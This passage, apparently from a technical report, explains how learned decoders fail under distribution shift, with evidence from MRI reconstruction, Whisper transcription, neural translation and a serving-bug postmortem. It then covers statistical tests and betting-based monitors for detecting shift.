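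Only the probability calculation needs to match exactly, because a rounding difference in the inverse transform normally changes the pixels too little to see. Integer arithmetic guarantees that the decoder recovers the latent, but it cannot restore content that the latent lacks, so two machines using it would both produce 2254-7664.

### MRI from too few measurements

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how strongly the image varies at coarse and fine scales. The full set of measurements is called k-space, and a mathematical operation, the Fourier transform F, connects it to the image. According to *Linear fine-tuning*, standard scans take so long that patients become uncomfortable and their movements spoil the images. To save time, a scanner can measure only some of the frequencies:

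y = MFx + w,

where M selects the frequencies and w is noise. There are then fewer measurements than pixels, so many images fit the same data.

A row of four pixels is enough to show this. Suppose the scanner measures two of the four frequencies, the sum of all the pixels and the difference between the odd and even positions. The uniform row (5, 5, 5, 5) and the row (6, 5, 4, 5), which has a bright spot, both give 20 and 0, so these measurements cannot distinguish them. A decoder trained on uniform tissue would presumably output the uniform row. That output would match the measurements even if the scanned row had the bright spot and the spot was a lesion.

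All reconstruction methods need an assumption to choose between such images. Classical methods assume that an image has a simple description, and look for the x that minimises

‖MFx − y‖² + λ‖Wx‖₁.

The first term keeps x close to the measurements. The second penalises images that need many large coefficients under a chosen transform W. A trained network learns from past scans which images are plausible. An untrained network is fitted from scratch to each scan, and its structure favours plausible images.

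In the terms used for the radio link, a change in sampling pattern is a channel mismatch. A different organ or contrast type changes the source, and a different scanner may change both the source and the channel.

### Whether classical reconstruction is safer

Some researchers have argued that trained networks trade robustness for image quality. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) tested this by comparing how trained networks, untrained networks and classical methods handle small perturbations chosen to degrade the reconstruction, distribution shifts and the recovery of fine details.

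The study found that the trained networks and the classical methods were both sensitive to the chosen perturbations, and it did not find the trained networks more sensitive. Methods that were more accurate on familiar data were usually also more accurate under the distribution shifts. Methods with better overall image quality also recovered small features better. The study therefore found no general safety advantage in choosing a classical method with lower image quality.

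Methods can keep the same ranking on new data even when they all perform worse. Suppose two methods score 0.90 and 0.85 on familiar scans, but 0.80 and 0.76 on scans from a new hospital. Average scores across scans are also a poor guide to how well a method reconstructs an individual lesion. Radiologists who reviewed entries in the fastMRI challenge, a public MRI reconstruction competition, saw hallucinated structures in some of them.

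The way a method fails may matter as much as its average error. A classical method can also lose a lesion, because it too makes an assumption, which is that images are simple. But its formula can be inspected and does not depend on which patients were in a training set. Accuracy scores don't measure whether radiologists can recognise its mistakes more easily than a learned method's.

### Noise and processed training data

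An MRI scanner can speed up a scan by collecting less data with several receiver coils and using the differences between the coils to fill in the rest. This amplifies noise unevenly across the image, and the g-factor measures the amplification at each point. For a network trained on uniform noise, this is a distribution shift even if the training data included similar patients and the same organ.

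*SNRAware* tested denoising networks on real-time cine scans of the heart (moving pictures) and perfusion scans (which show blood flow into the heart muscle). The table gives the average signal-to-noise ratio in the blood inside the heart, as a plain ratio.

| Training | Cine, g-factor about 4 | Perfusion, g-factor about 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| Full method | 70.0 | 74.1 |
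| Without g-factor maps | 22.2 | 70.1 |
| Without realistic MR noise | 19.3 | 59.1 |

Leaving out the g-factor maps removed most of the benefit for the cine scans but very little for the perfusion scans. This fits the explanation that the harm grows with the gap between the training noise and the real noise, although the two types of scan differ in other ways.

A decoder could raise the signal-to-noise ratio by smoothing away a small scar along with the noise, so a high ratio does not prove that the content is right. The study also measured the contrast-to-noise ratio between blood and heart muscle. Without g-factor maps, this ratio fell from 49.7 to 14.8 for cine but stayed almost the same for perfusion, at 56.6 compared with 57.4.

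Realistic training data are hard to obtain. *A Systematic Review and Identification of the Challenges of Deep Learning Techniques* notes that hospitals do not normally keep raw k-space data, which limits how well networks trained on small samples generalise. Researchers can instead calculate k-space from finished images in a public database, but the scanner's software has already processed those images, so results on them can be too optimistic. Shimron and colleagues call this problem "implicit data crimes".

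Suppose a scanner measures 256 by 256 frequencies and its software adds zeros around them to produce a smoother image of 512 by 512 pixels. A researcher converts the image back to k-space and keeps only the central quarter to simulate a scan four times as fast. That quarter contains all 65,536 frequencies that the scanner measured, so the reconstruction looks nearly perfect. A real scan at that speed would measure only 16,384 of them, and the decoder would have to fill in the rest.

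## Evidence from speech recognition, translation and language models

Where data is missing, a reconstructed scan shows a smooth patch, but a speech recogniser or translation system can produce a complete, grammatical sentence.

### How a text decoder chooses each word

A text decoder produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. For position t it calculates

p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, z),

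the probability of every possible next token, given its own earlier tokens and the encoded input z. It selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats this until it selects a special token that ends the text.

An idealised decoder multiplies each word's probability given the earlier words by how well the word fits the sound, then scales the results to sum to 100%. Suppose the text so far is "Thank you for", and from those words alone "watching" has a probability of 60%, "waiting" 10% and all other words together 30%. If the speaker clearly says "waiting", and the sound fits that word 100 times as well as any other, the probability of "waiting" rises to 92%. If the recording contains only noise, every word fits equally well, so "watching" stays at 60% and the decoder tends toward familiar output, as described earlier.

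The end token competes with word tokens for probability in the same way. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, points out that a decoder has no token for silence, so it can output nothing only by emitting the end token. If training rarely paired silence with an empty transcript, the end token gets a low probability.

During training, a decoder usually predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but in operation it predicts from the words it has already generated. Researchers call this difference exposure bias. An invented word therefore makes other words that fit it more likely. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) links exposure bias to hallucinations on unfamiliar text.

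### Invented sentences in Whisper transcripts

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser, in September 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers split nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each.

The researchers transcribed every segment twice in April and May 2023. A program then selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the person had spoken. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. This is probably an undercount, because the search missed any invented text that was identical in both transcripts.

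Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%; made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%; and false authority, such as thanks to viewers or links to websites, in 8%. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript added that he killed several people. The rest of such transcripts was often highly accurate, which probably made the invented text more believable.

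The invented words often changed between runs, but the same segments kept failing in 312 of 374 runs. The earlier suggestion to test by sending the same input again would therefore require looking for repeated failure instead of a repeated wrong answer.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses are a plausible reason, since 41% of the aphasia recordings' duration had no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Within each group, however, the silent share differed little between segments with and without invented text. Among speakers with aphasia, it averaged 42.4% in segments with invented text and 40.6% in the others. In the study's regression, raising the silent share from 15% to 41% increases the odds of invented text by about 28%. Pauses are only part of the explanation, since longer utterances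 also increased the odds.

The choice of model also matters. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable invented text on the same segments, so unfamiliar audio alone was not enough to cause the failure. The comparison favours these services, though, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed, and the other services might fail on other segments.

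### Recordings without speech

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that hallucination is easier to measure on audio without speech, because the correct transcript is empty, so any text is a hallucination. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such files. It produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them.

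The researchers' most useful experiment for separating causes started with 80 speech recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly. They added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. The table shows the results when the added sound did not overlap the speech.

| Length of each added sound | Transcripts with a detected hallucination |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% |
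| 20 seconds | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% |

The speech was the same throughout, so the added sound accounts for essentially all of the increase. The detector checked only for repeated loops and a list of known phrases, so the true rates could be higher.

Unfamiliar sound is only part of the cause. Whisper decodes audio in 30-second windows and applies extra rules to longer recordings, which Barański and colleagues think contributes to the problem. The average rate also rose from 19.5% to 28.2% when the decoder tracked five candidate texts instead of one. In another test, removing the non-speech parts beforehand with a good voice detector cut the rate from 21.3% to 0.2%.

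About 35% of Whisper's hallucinations on non-speech files were "thank you" or "thanks for watching". Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. If some of those transcripts paired closing music with thanks that nobody spoke, the errors would come from wrong labels that the decoder learned correctly, and they would occur even without a distribution shift.

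The problem persists in Whisper large-v3, which Zolkepli says is still the production default in 2026. The model produced words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of room tone and 89.9% of 1,168 recordings of other non-speech sounds. Both figures rise to 100% if a lone full stop counts as output, so published rates are comparable only under the same definition of output.

Tests on ordinary speech collections can miss the problem. Zolkepli searched transcripts of 8,000 clips from each of several collections for endless loops and for words where a voice detector found no speech. These failures appeared in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube audio cut to the spoken parts. Developers who train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts usually remove the invented ones first, so the new models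 get few examples that teach them to return nothing.

Adding non-speech audio to the training data can make a model miss real speech. One version of Whisper tuned for Malay with such data produced words on only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, but it recovered just 41.1% of phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore trained on both non-speech audio and spoken versions of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best model produced words on 2.4% of room-tone recordings and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, which suggests that gaps in the training examples cause much of the failure. However, the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

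The problem is no longer specific to OpenAI, as Koenecke and colleagues believed it was in early 2024. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports invented text on 25.2% of noise recordings for Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, and on 29.3% for FunASR. The paper promotes its own method, which scored 4.5% on a test set its researchers assembled, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

### When the speech itself is unfamiliar

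In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, mostly on recordings of people speaking in different settings. A language model compared each transcript with the correct one and judged whether it contained a hallucination. Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate was 0.3% on audiobooks, 10.1% on meetings and 17.6% on air traffic control.

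The researchers measured shift by how far a model's average internal activations moved between audiobooks and each other kind of recording. They report a correlation of 0.91 between this distance and the increase in hallucinations. Mild changes did little harm, and the hallucination rate was only 0.4% on audiobooks with added noise.

The correlation does not show how much of the increase comes from shift. Meetings are less familiar than audiobooks, but they are also harder to transcribe, because people interrupt each other and sit far from the microphone. Some of the recordings may have been in the models' training data. The labels are uncertain too. On a sample of badly wrong transcripts, the language model's labels matched a human annotator's 60% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 71% of the time.

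Reliance on earlier words cannot explain every case that the judge labelled a hallucination. HuBERT has no separate text decoder, yet its hallucination rate on meetings was 29.5%, almost three times that of Whisper large-v3.

### Translation outside the training domain

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) addressed the question of difficulty more directly in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a neural German–English system on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences and tested it on medical, legal and software texts, film subtitles and the Koran. For comparison, they trained an older statistical system, which assembles translations from stored phrases and, unlike the neural system, has an explicit mechanism for covering the whole source sentence.

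One of the researchers judged 100 sentence pairs from each domain without knowing which system had produced the translations. The researcher compared each translation with its source to judge adequacy, but saw only the translation when judging fluency, because a fluent sentence can make a wrong translation seem better. The team counted a translation as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent.

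| Translation | Hallucinations, medical text | Hallucinations, average of other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 2% | 35% |
| Statistical | 1% | 4% |
| Human reference | 2% | 2% |

The neural system translated a German sentence that means "But be subtle about it" as a statement about how drugs behave in patients with kidney problems. Outside medicine, 84% of its translations were inadequate, compared with 57% of the statistical system's. But the statistical system's failures were usually clumsy enough for a reader to notice. The shift was the same for both systems, so the large difference in hallucinations must come from their design.

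Müller and colleagues also trained a neural system on all five domains to check whether the other texts were simply harder to translate. The next table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test text | Trained on medical text only | Trained on all five domains |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 62.3 |
| Software | 17.1 | 44.7 |
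| Subtitles | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Koran | 1.1 | 15.9 |

Once training includes legal examples, legal text scores the same as medical text, so the shift explains its entire gap. On average, the other four domains scored 49.8 points below medical text, and training on them recovered 23.7 points, just under half. The paper concludes that these texts are not inherently harder, which fits the legal text but is difficult to reconcile with the Koran and the subtitles, which still scored below 20. Their low scores may partly reflect freer human translations, which give fewer exact matches. The researchers did not repeat the fluency and adequacy judgments for the system trained on all domains, so we cannot tell how much of the 35% hallucination rate comes from the shift.

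Unfamiliar words were not the main cause either. The software texts scored five times as high as the subtitles, even though about 20% of their words had never appeared in training, compared with 18% for the subtitles.

Early attempts to reduce hallucinations helped only a little. The best method in the 2019 study trained the system to reconstruct the source from its translation, and reduced hallucinations from 35% to 29%. Minimum risk training, tested in the 2020 study of exposure bias, scores complete translations that the model itself generates. It improved BLEU scores, but hallucination rates outside the training domain were still 33% to 35%. *Progressive Translation* (2023) uses the same definition of hallucination and still describes the problem as more pronounced outside the training domain.

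The larger change since then is in the training data. General-purpose language models now translate as one of many tasks and learn from far more varied text than medical leaflets. The 35% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often they hallucinate. The figure is more relevant where training data remain narrow. Müller and colleagues also tested translation into Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers. They had 100,000 training pairs, mostly legal text and press releases. The BLEU score fell from 52.5 on familiar text to 18.9 on blogs.

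### Faults in the serving system

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude received degraded answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this entirely to infrastructure bugs. The bugs changed the operating conditions, not the user data.

The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for an upcoming version that could handle inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had much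 worse results than others.

The second bug was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers with Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

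The third bug affected the step that finds the most probable next tokens. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens highest. An earlier workaround for this had hidden a deeper fault in the fast approximate search used in this step. When Anthropic removed the workaround in late August, the search sometimes dropped the most probable token. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% and the search drops the first, the other two rise to 67% and 33%, so the model chooses them more often than it should. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

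Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. They missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the evaluations were noisy. If misrouting lowered accuracy from 80% to 60% on 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it would almost certainly not detect the change. Even at the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by only 3.2 points.

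User reports revealed the problem. The first reports, in early August, looked like normal complaints, but by the end of the month they were frequent enough to prompt an investigation. The symptoms differed between platforms and did not point to one cause, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. After further user reports, Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September.

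Anthropic's evaluations missed the failure, but it was not silent if user feedback counts as a routine check. Thai characters in an English answer are easier to notice than a plausible wrong word. Anthropic gives the share of requests that each routing error affected, but not how many answers became wrong, so the harm remains unmeasured. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

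### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to study a language model's internal activations. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the encoder maps these activations to a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from the few nonzero ones. Training balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity. One autoencoder in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 16,384 latent features, with a target of 32 active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so a researcher can label it.

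A distribution shift can make a feature's label wrong without increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates and the autoencoder uses one feature at a time. In its training text, the direction (1, 0) represents legal language and (0.6, 0.8) represents quoted speech. New text combines legal language of strength 3 with an unfamiliar concept of strength 4 along (0, 1). The activation is (3, 4), which equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder therefore reconstructs it perfectly using only the feature labeled "quoted speech", although the text contains no quoted speech.

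Published results give only indirect evidence of how often distribution shift changes the meaning of learned features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Even if such a detector were perfect, the features might not keep their meaning on those inputs, because a feature could signal a shift precisely by responding to the wrong thing.

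Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to Whisper's audio encoder. They found that a linear rule could separate activations that led to hallucinations from those that did not. Adjusting the autoencoder's features reduced hallucinations on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. The encoder's output therefore already contained the information needed to avoid many of the hallucinations. These results suggest that the features can be useful on audio where Whisper fails, but they do not show how well an autoencoder fitted to one kind of data works on another.

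Poor results on new data can also have causes other than shift. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* states that its guarantees apply to simple predictors refitted to the reconstructed activations, but not to the language model's own later layers, which stay fixed and may be unable to use the reconstruction. Replacing the original activations with a reconstruction can therefore cause a mismatch like that between model versions, even on familiar text. To isolate the effect of shift, a researcher would have to measure the loss from this replacement on familiar text and subtract it from the loss on unfamiliar text.

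## Detecting that inputs or latents have changed

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples come from the same distribution. It needs no labels, so the control room can run it on the frames and latents it already has.

### The procedure

The engineer first stores a reference sample from a period when the link worked well. The sample should exclude training images, because a network may respond differently to examples it has already seen. The system then collects a window of live data, such as the last 500 frames. Because a frame has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, the system next reduces each frame to a short list of numbers. The latent is convenient for this because the link already computes it.

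A test then compares the two sets and returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. With an alarm threshold of 5%, about one unshifted window in 20 causes a false alarm.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares reference and live values for one coordinate of the list at a time. It calculates the share of each set that falls below every level, and the result is the largest difference between the two shares. If the difference is largest at 0.2, with 40% of reference values and 65% of live values below 0.2, the result is 0.25.

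Testing 32 coordinates gives 32 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the system raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Repeating a test over time also adds chances of a false alarm. An hourly test at a threshold of 0.05 averages 1.2 false alarms a day on an unchanged stream.

Testing coordinates separately can miss a change in how they vary together. Suppose two coordinates always had the same sign in training and now always have opposite signs. Each one alone may look exactly as before. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists instead:

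MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are two reference examples, b and b′ are two live ones, and k is a similarity score, usually k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ). The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. With this k, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For example, let the reference values be 0 and 1, the live values 2 and 3, and σ = 1. The similarity within each set is e⁻¹, or 0.368, and the average between the sets is 0.101, so the estimate of MMD² is 0.53. To find the p-value, the engineer pools the examples, splits them at random many times and finds the fraction of splits that give an estimate at least as large. Four values allow only six splits, and two of them give 0.53, so the p-value is one third, which is weak evidence of a change even though the two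 sets are completely separate.

### The founding comparison

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many versions of this procedure on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating, moving and enlarging images, removing examples of one class, and making small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. Some tests combined two of these. They applied most shifts at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images.

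The reductions included standard linear methods, autoencoders with trained or random weights, and the outputs of an ordinary image classifier. The researchers also trained a domain classifier to tell reference images from live ones, and tested whether it beat chance on held-out images. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that some of these methods detected at a 5% threshold.

| Reduction and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
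|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Random autoencoder, KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Classifier probabilities, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's chosen class, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Random autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier probabilities, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |

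The researchers ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because it compares every pair.

The classifier's probabilities did best overall, which has a theoretical explanation under label shift. Suppose a detector reports "occupied" for 90% of occupied crossings and 5% of empty ones. If the share of occupied crossings rises from 10% to 20%, the share of "occupied" reports rises from 13.5% to 22%. A change in class frequencies always changes the share of "occupied" reports, unless the detector reports "occupied" equally often for both classes. With more classes, a change in class frequencies always changes the distribution of outputs if the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it gives each answer for each true class, is invertible.

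Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the method also worked well on other shifts. One likely reason is that it runs fewer tests, so each test can use a looser significance threshold. With ten class probabilities the threshold is 0.5% each, compared with 0.0016% for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The probabilities also keep more information than the chosen class, because a classifier can become less certain without changing its answer. But the advantage depended on the test, since MMD on the same probabilities detected only half of the shifts with 1,000 images.

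Detection depended more on the size of the shift than on the method. KS tests on the probabilities detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of small ones.

### How many examples a test needs

The simplest case is a test of whether the mean of one number has moved. Suppose the reference sample is so large that the old mean and standard deviation are effectively known. For 5% false alarms and a 90% chance of detecting a real shift, the required number of independent examples is

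n = ((1.96 + 1.28)/δ)² ≈ 10.5/δ²,

where δ is the shift in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 1.28 from the 90% chance of detection. A shift of 0.5 needs about 42 examples, and a shift of 0.1 needs about 1,050.

Several things raise these numbers. If the reference sample is the same size as the live one, each needs about 2,100 examples to detect a shift of 0.1. If the engineer tests 32 coordinates with the Bonferroni correction and only one has shifted, the live sample needs nearly 2,000 examples. If only 10% of frames shift, by 0.5 each, the mean shifts by 0.05 and the test needs about 4,200 examples.

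Channel noise also increases the number of frames needed to detect a change. In example 1, the received value has a variance of 1.25 instead of 1, so a change that takes 1,050 frames to detect at the camera takes about 1,310 in the control room.

Video frames are also far from independent. At 25 frames a second, 1,050 frames cover only 42 seconds, and most are nearly identical. If the junction yields about one independent frame a minute, collecting enough for the test takes 17.5 hours. That period includes both day and night, so the reference sample needs the same mix.

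### Later comparisons

The best reduction depends on the type of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta et al., 2024) compared tests on classifier outputs with MMD tests on image features. The output tests were much better at detecting changes in disease prevalence, while the feature tests were better at detecting scanner changes. With 250 breast-imaging examinations, the output test detected 25% of scanner shifts, while tests on features from any trained encoder detected at least 80%.

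The researchers recommend encoders trained without labels, because an encoder trained for one diagnosis mainly keeps the information needed for that diagnosis. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025), by contrast, monitors wireless networks by testing the internal features of a small neural network trained on the original labelled data.

Roschewitz and colleagues also try to identify the type of shift. They estimate the new class frequencies, resample the reference images to match them, and repeat the feature test. If the difference disappears, they attribute it to class frequencies. If it persists, they conclude that the appearance of the images has changed, with or without a change in class frequencies. The frequency estimate can be wrong when a new scanner makes healthy tissue look diseased, because this changes the classifier's outputs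 much as an increase in disease would.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested shift detection with three software libraries on aerial photographs. A classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% when the photographs came from a different collection. Detection generally improved as the number of images tested together grew from 16 to 64, although one test, Cramér–von Mises, did well with 16. Methods that scored each photograph separately gave results sooner but were much weaker, with AUROC values of 0.71 to 0.77.

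Their window detection rate counts only shifted windows, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) added artificial drift to a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. Three tests raised alarms at every drifted position, but also at 98% to 100% of the positions without added drift. KS failed because some columns behaved like identifiers, whose values differed between the reference rows and later rows even without added drift. A date printed on every camera frame could cause the same problem.

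A faster approximation of MMD worked better after the researchers set its alarm threshold using data from before the drift. Under strong drift, it raised alarms at 80.4% of drifted positions and 3.2% of the others. The 3.2% is slightly too low because the researchers had also used some of those positions to set the threshold. Under weak drift, which changed less than 0.6% of the labels, the method was unreliable.

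Pullu and colleagues also repeated some of the experiments in *Failing Loudly*, but not those with the best-performing method, KS tests on classifier probabilities. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

### Continuous monitoring by betting

An engineer who tests every hour for years will eventually get a false alarm at any fixed threshold. A conformal test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method before extending it.

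The monitor gives each new example a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest reference example. The example's rank p is the share of scores, among the reference examples and all earlier live ones, that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the new example is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so p is uniform between 0 and 1.

An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the ranks are not uniform. To bet on small ranks, which belong to strange examples, the gambler can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p for an example with rank p. This factor averages exactly 1 when p is uniform, so the game is fair if nothing has changed. The monitor updates the wealth by this factor as each example arrives.

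| New example | Rank p | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.19 |

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100. On an unchanged stream, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. If it were higher, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped at 100 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This 1% limit holds however often the engineer checks the result.

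If every new example is stranger than all the old ones, the wealth grows by nearly half each time and reaches 100 after about 12 examples. If the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, reaching 100 takes a little over 20 examples. The gambler can also bet on large ranks, which would help detect fog if fog makes frames look unusually typical.

After 100 unshifted examples, a gambler who always bets on small ranks typically has a wealth of only about 0.01, so a later shift has to multiply it by 10,000 to trigger the alarm. Prinster and colleagues instead use a strategy that can switch bets or stop betting. They also use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the winnings of gamblers who start at different times. This procedure reacts faster but has a weaker guarantee. With a threshold of 20,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20,000 examples, or about two weeks at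 one example a minute.

Both guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely. Frames from a street camera are not exchangeable, because a long run of night frames begins every evening. Comparing night frames only with other night frames would help.

### Adapting the monitor

A standard martingale also raises alarms for shifts that do no harm. WATCH reduces these alarms by reweighting the old examples. If night frames are now twice as common as before, the monitor gives each old night frame twice its previous weight when computing p. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the weights are right and the correct answer for each input has not changed, the ranks become uniform again.

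An alarm from the weighted monitor therefore means that the relation between inputs and labels has changed or that the weights are wrong, perhaps because the new inputs are too unfamiliar. A second monitor that uses only inputs helps tell these apart. If it also detects a change, the shift in inputs is the more likely cause.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical spending data with a harmless shift in the inputs. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least the intended 90% of the time. The standard martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. To detect harmful concept shifts in three datasets, the weighted monitor needed an average of 116 to 190 examples, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked prediction errors directly with the same 1% limit on false alarms.

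The main monitor in these experiments used the gap between each prediction and its true value, so it needed labels to arrive promptly. A control room without labels could run only the second monitor. Early versions of the paper omitted the main theorem's condition that a new example may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The corrected version includes this condition and states that the experiments are unaffected.

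A fixed strangeness score reacts quickly if it targets only the change its designer expected, but more slowly if it covers many kinds of change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the gambler learn what to bet on from earlier examples. One version uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The bet's payoff depends on how far the answer for the next example differs from the average answer in a small calibration set.

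The adaptive monitors generally detected changes faster than fixed ones in restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes drafted by an AI system. The change in the notes came from a real model update at the University of California, San Francisco. Monitors that included general text features detected this change fastest, but the language model's questions showed what had changed. After the update, clinicians less often had to reorganise the drafts or remove unnecessary text. The false-alarm guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set, although 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

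### Harmless shifts

A more sensitive test is not always more useful, because it may detect changes that do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues split a collection of object photographs by viewing angle, using one half of the circle as reference data and the other as live data. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier remained just as accurate. They also found a harmless difference, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed came from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

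The sample-size formula explains why this happens. Detecting a shift of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 105,000 independent examples. A city with 100 similar cameras, each supplying one example a minute, would collect that many in 17.5 hours. In example 1, a shift of that size raises the mean squared error only from 0.20 to 0.200004. With enough data, then, the p-value mainly shows that the street has changed at least slightly, which the engineer could have assumed.

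Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give this as a reason to look for signs of harm rather than for any change in the inputs. A simpler improvement is to set a tolerance in advance and raise an alarm only when the shift exceeds it. The engineer can base the tolerance on the ordinary variation between weeks when the link worked well. This alarm still will not distinguish a small harmful shift from a large harmless one.

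### What a latent monitor cannot see

No test on the latents can detect a shift that leaves their distribution unchanged, such as the lamp faults in example 2. A test of the lamp's average brightness at the camera would need only about 200 frames to detect those faults.

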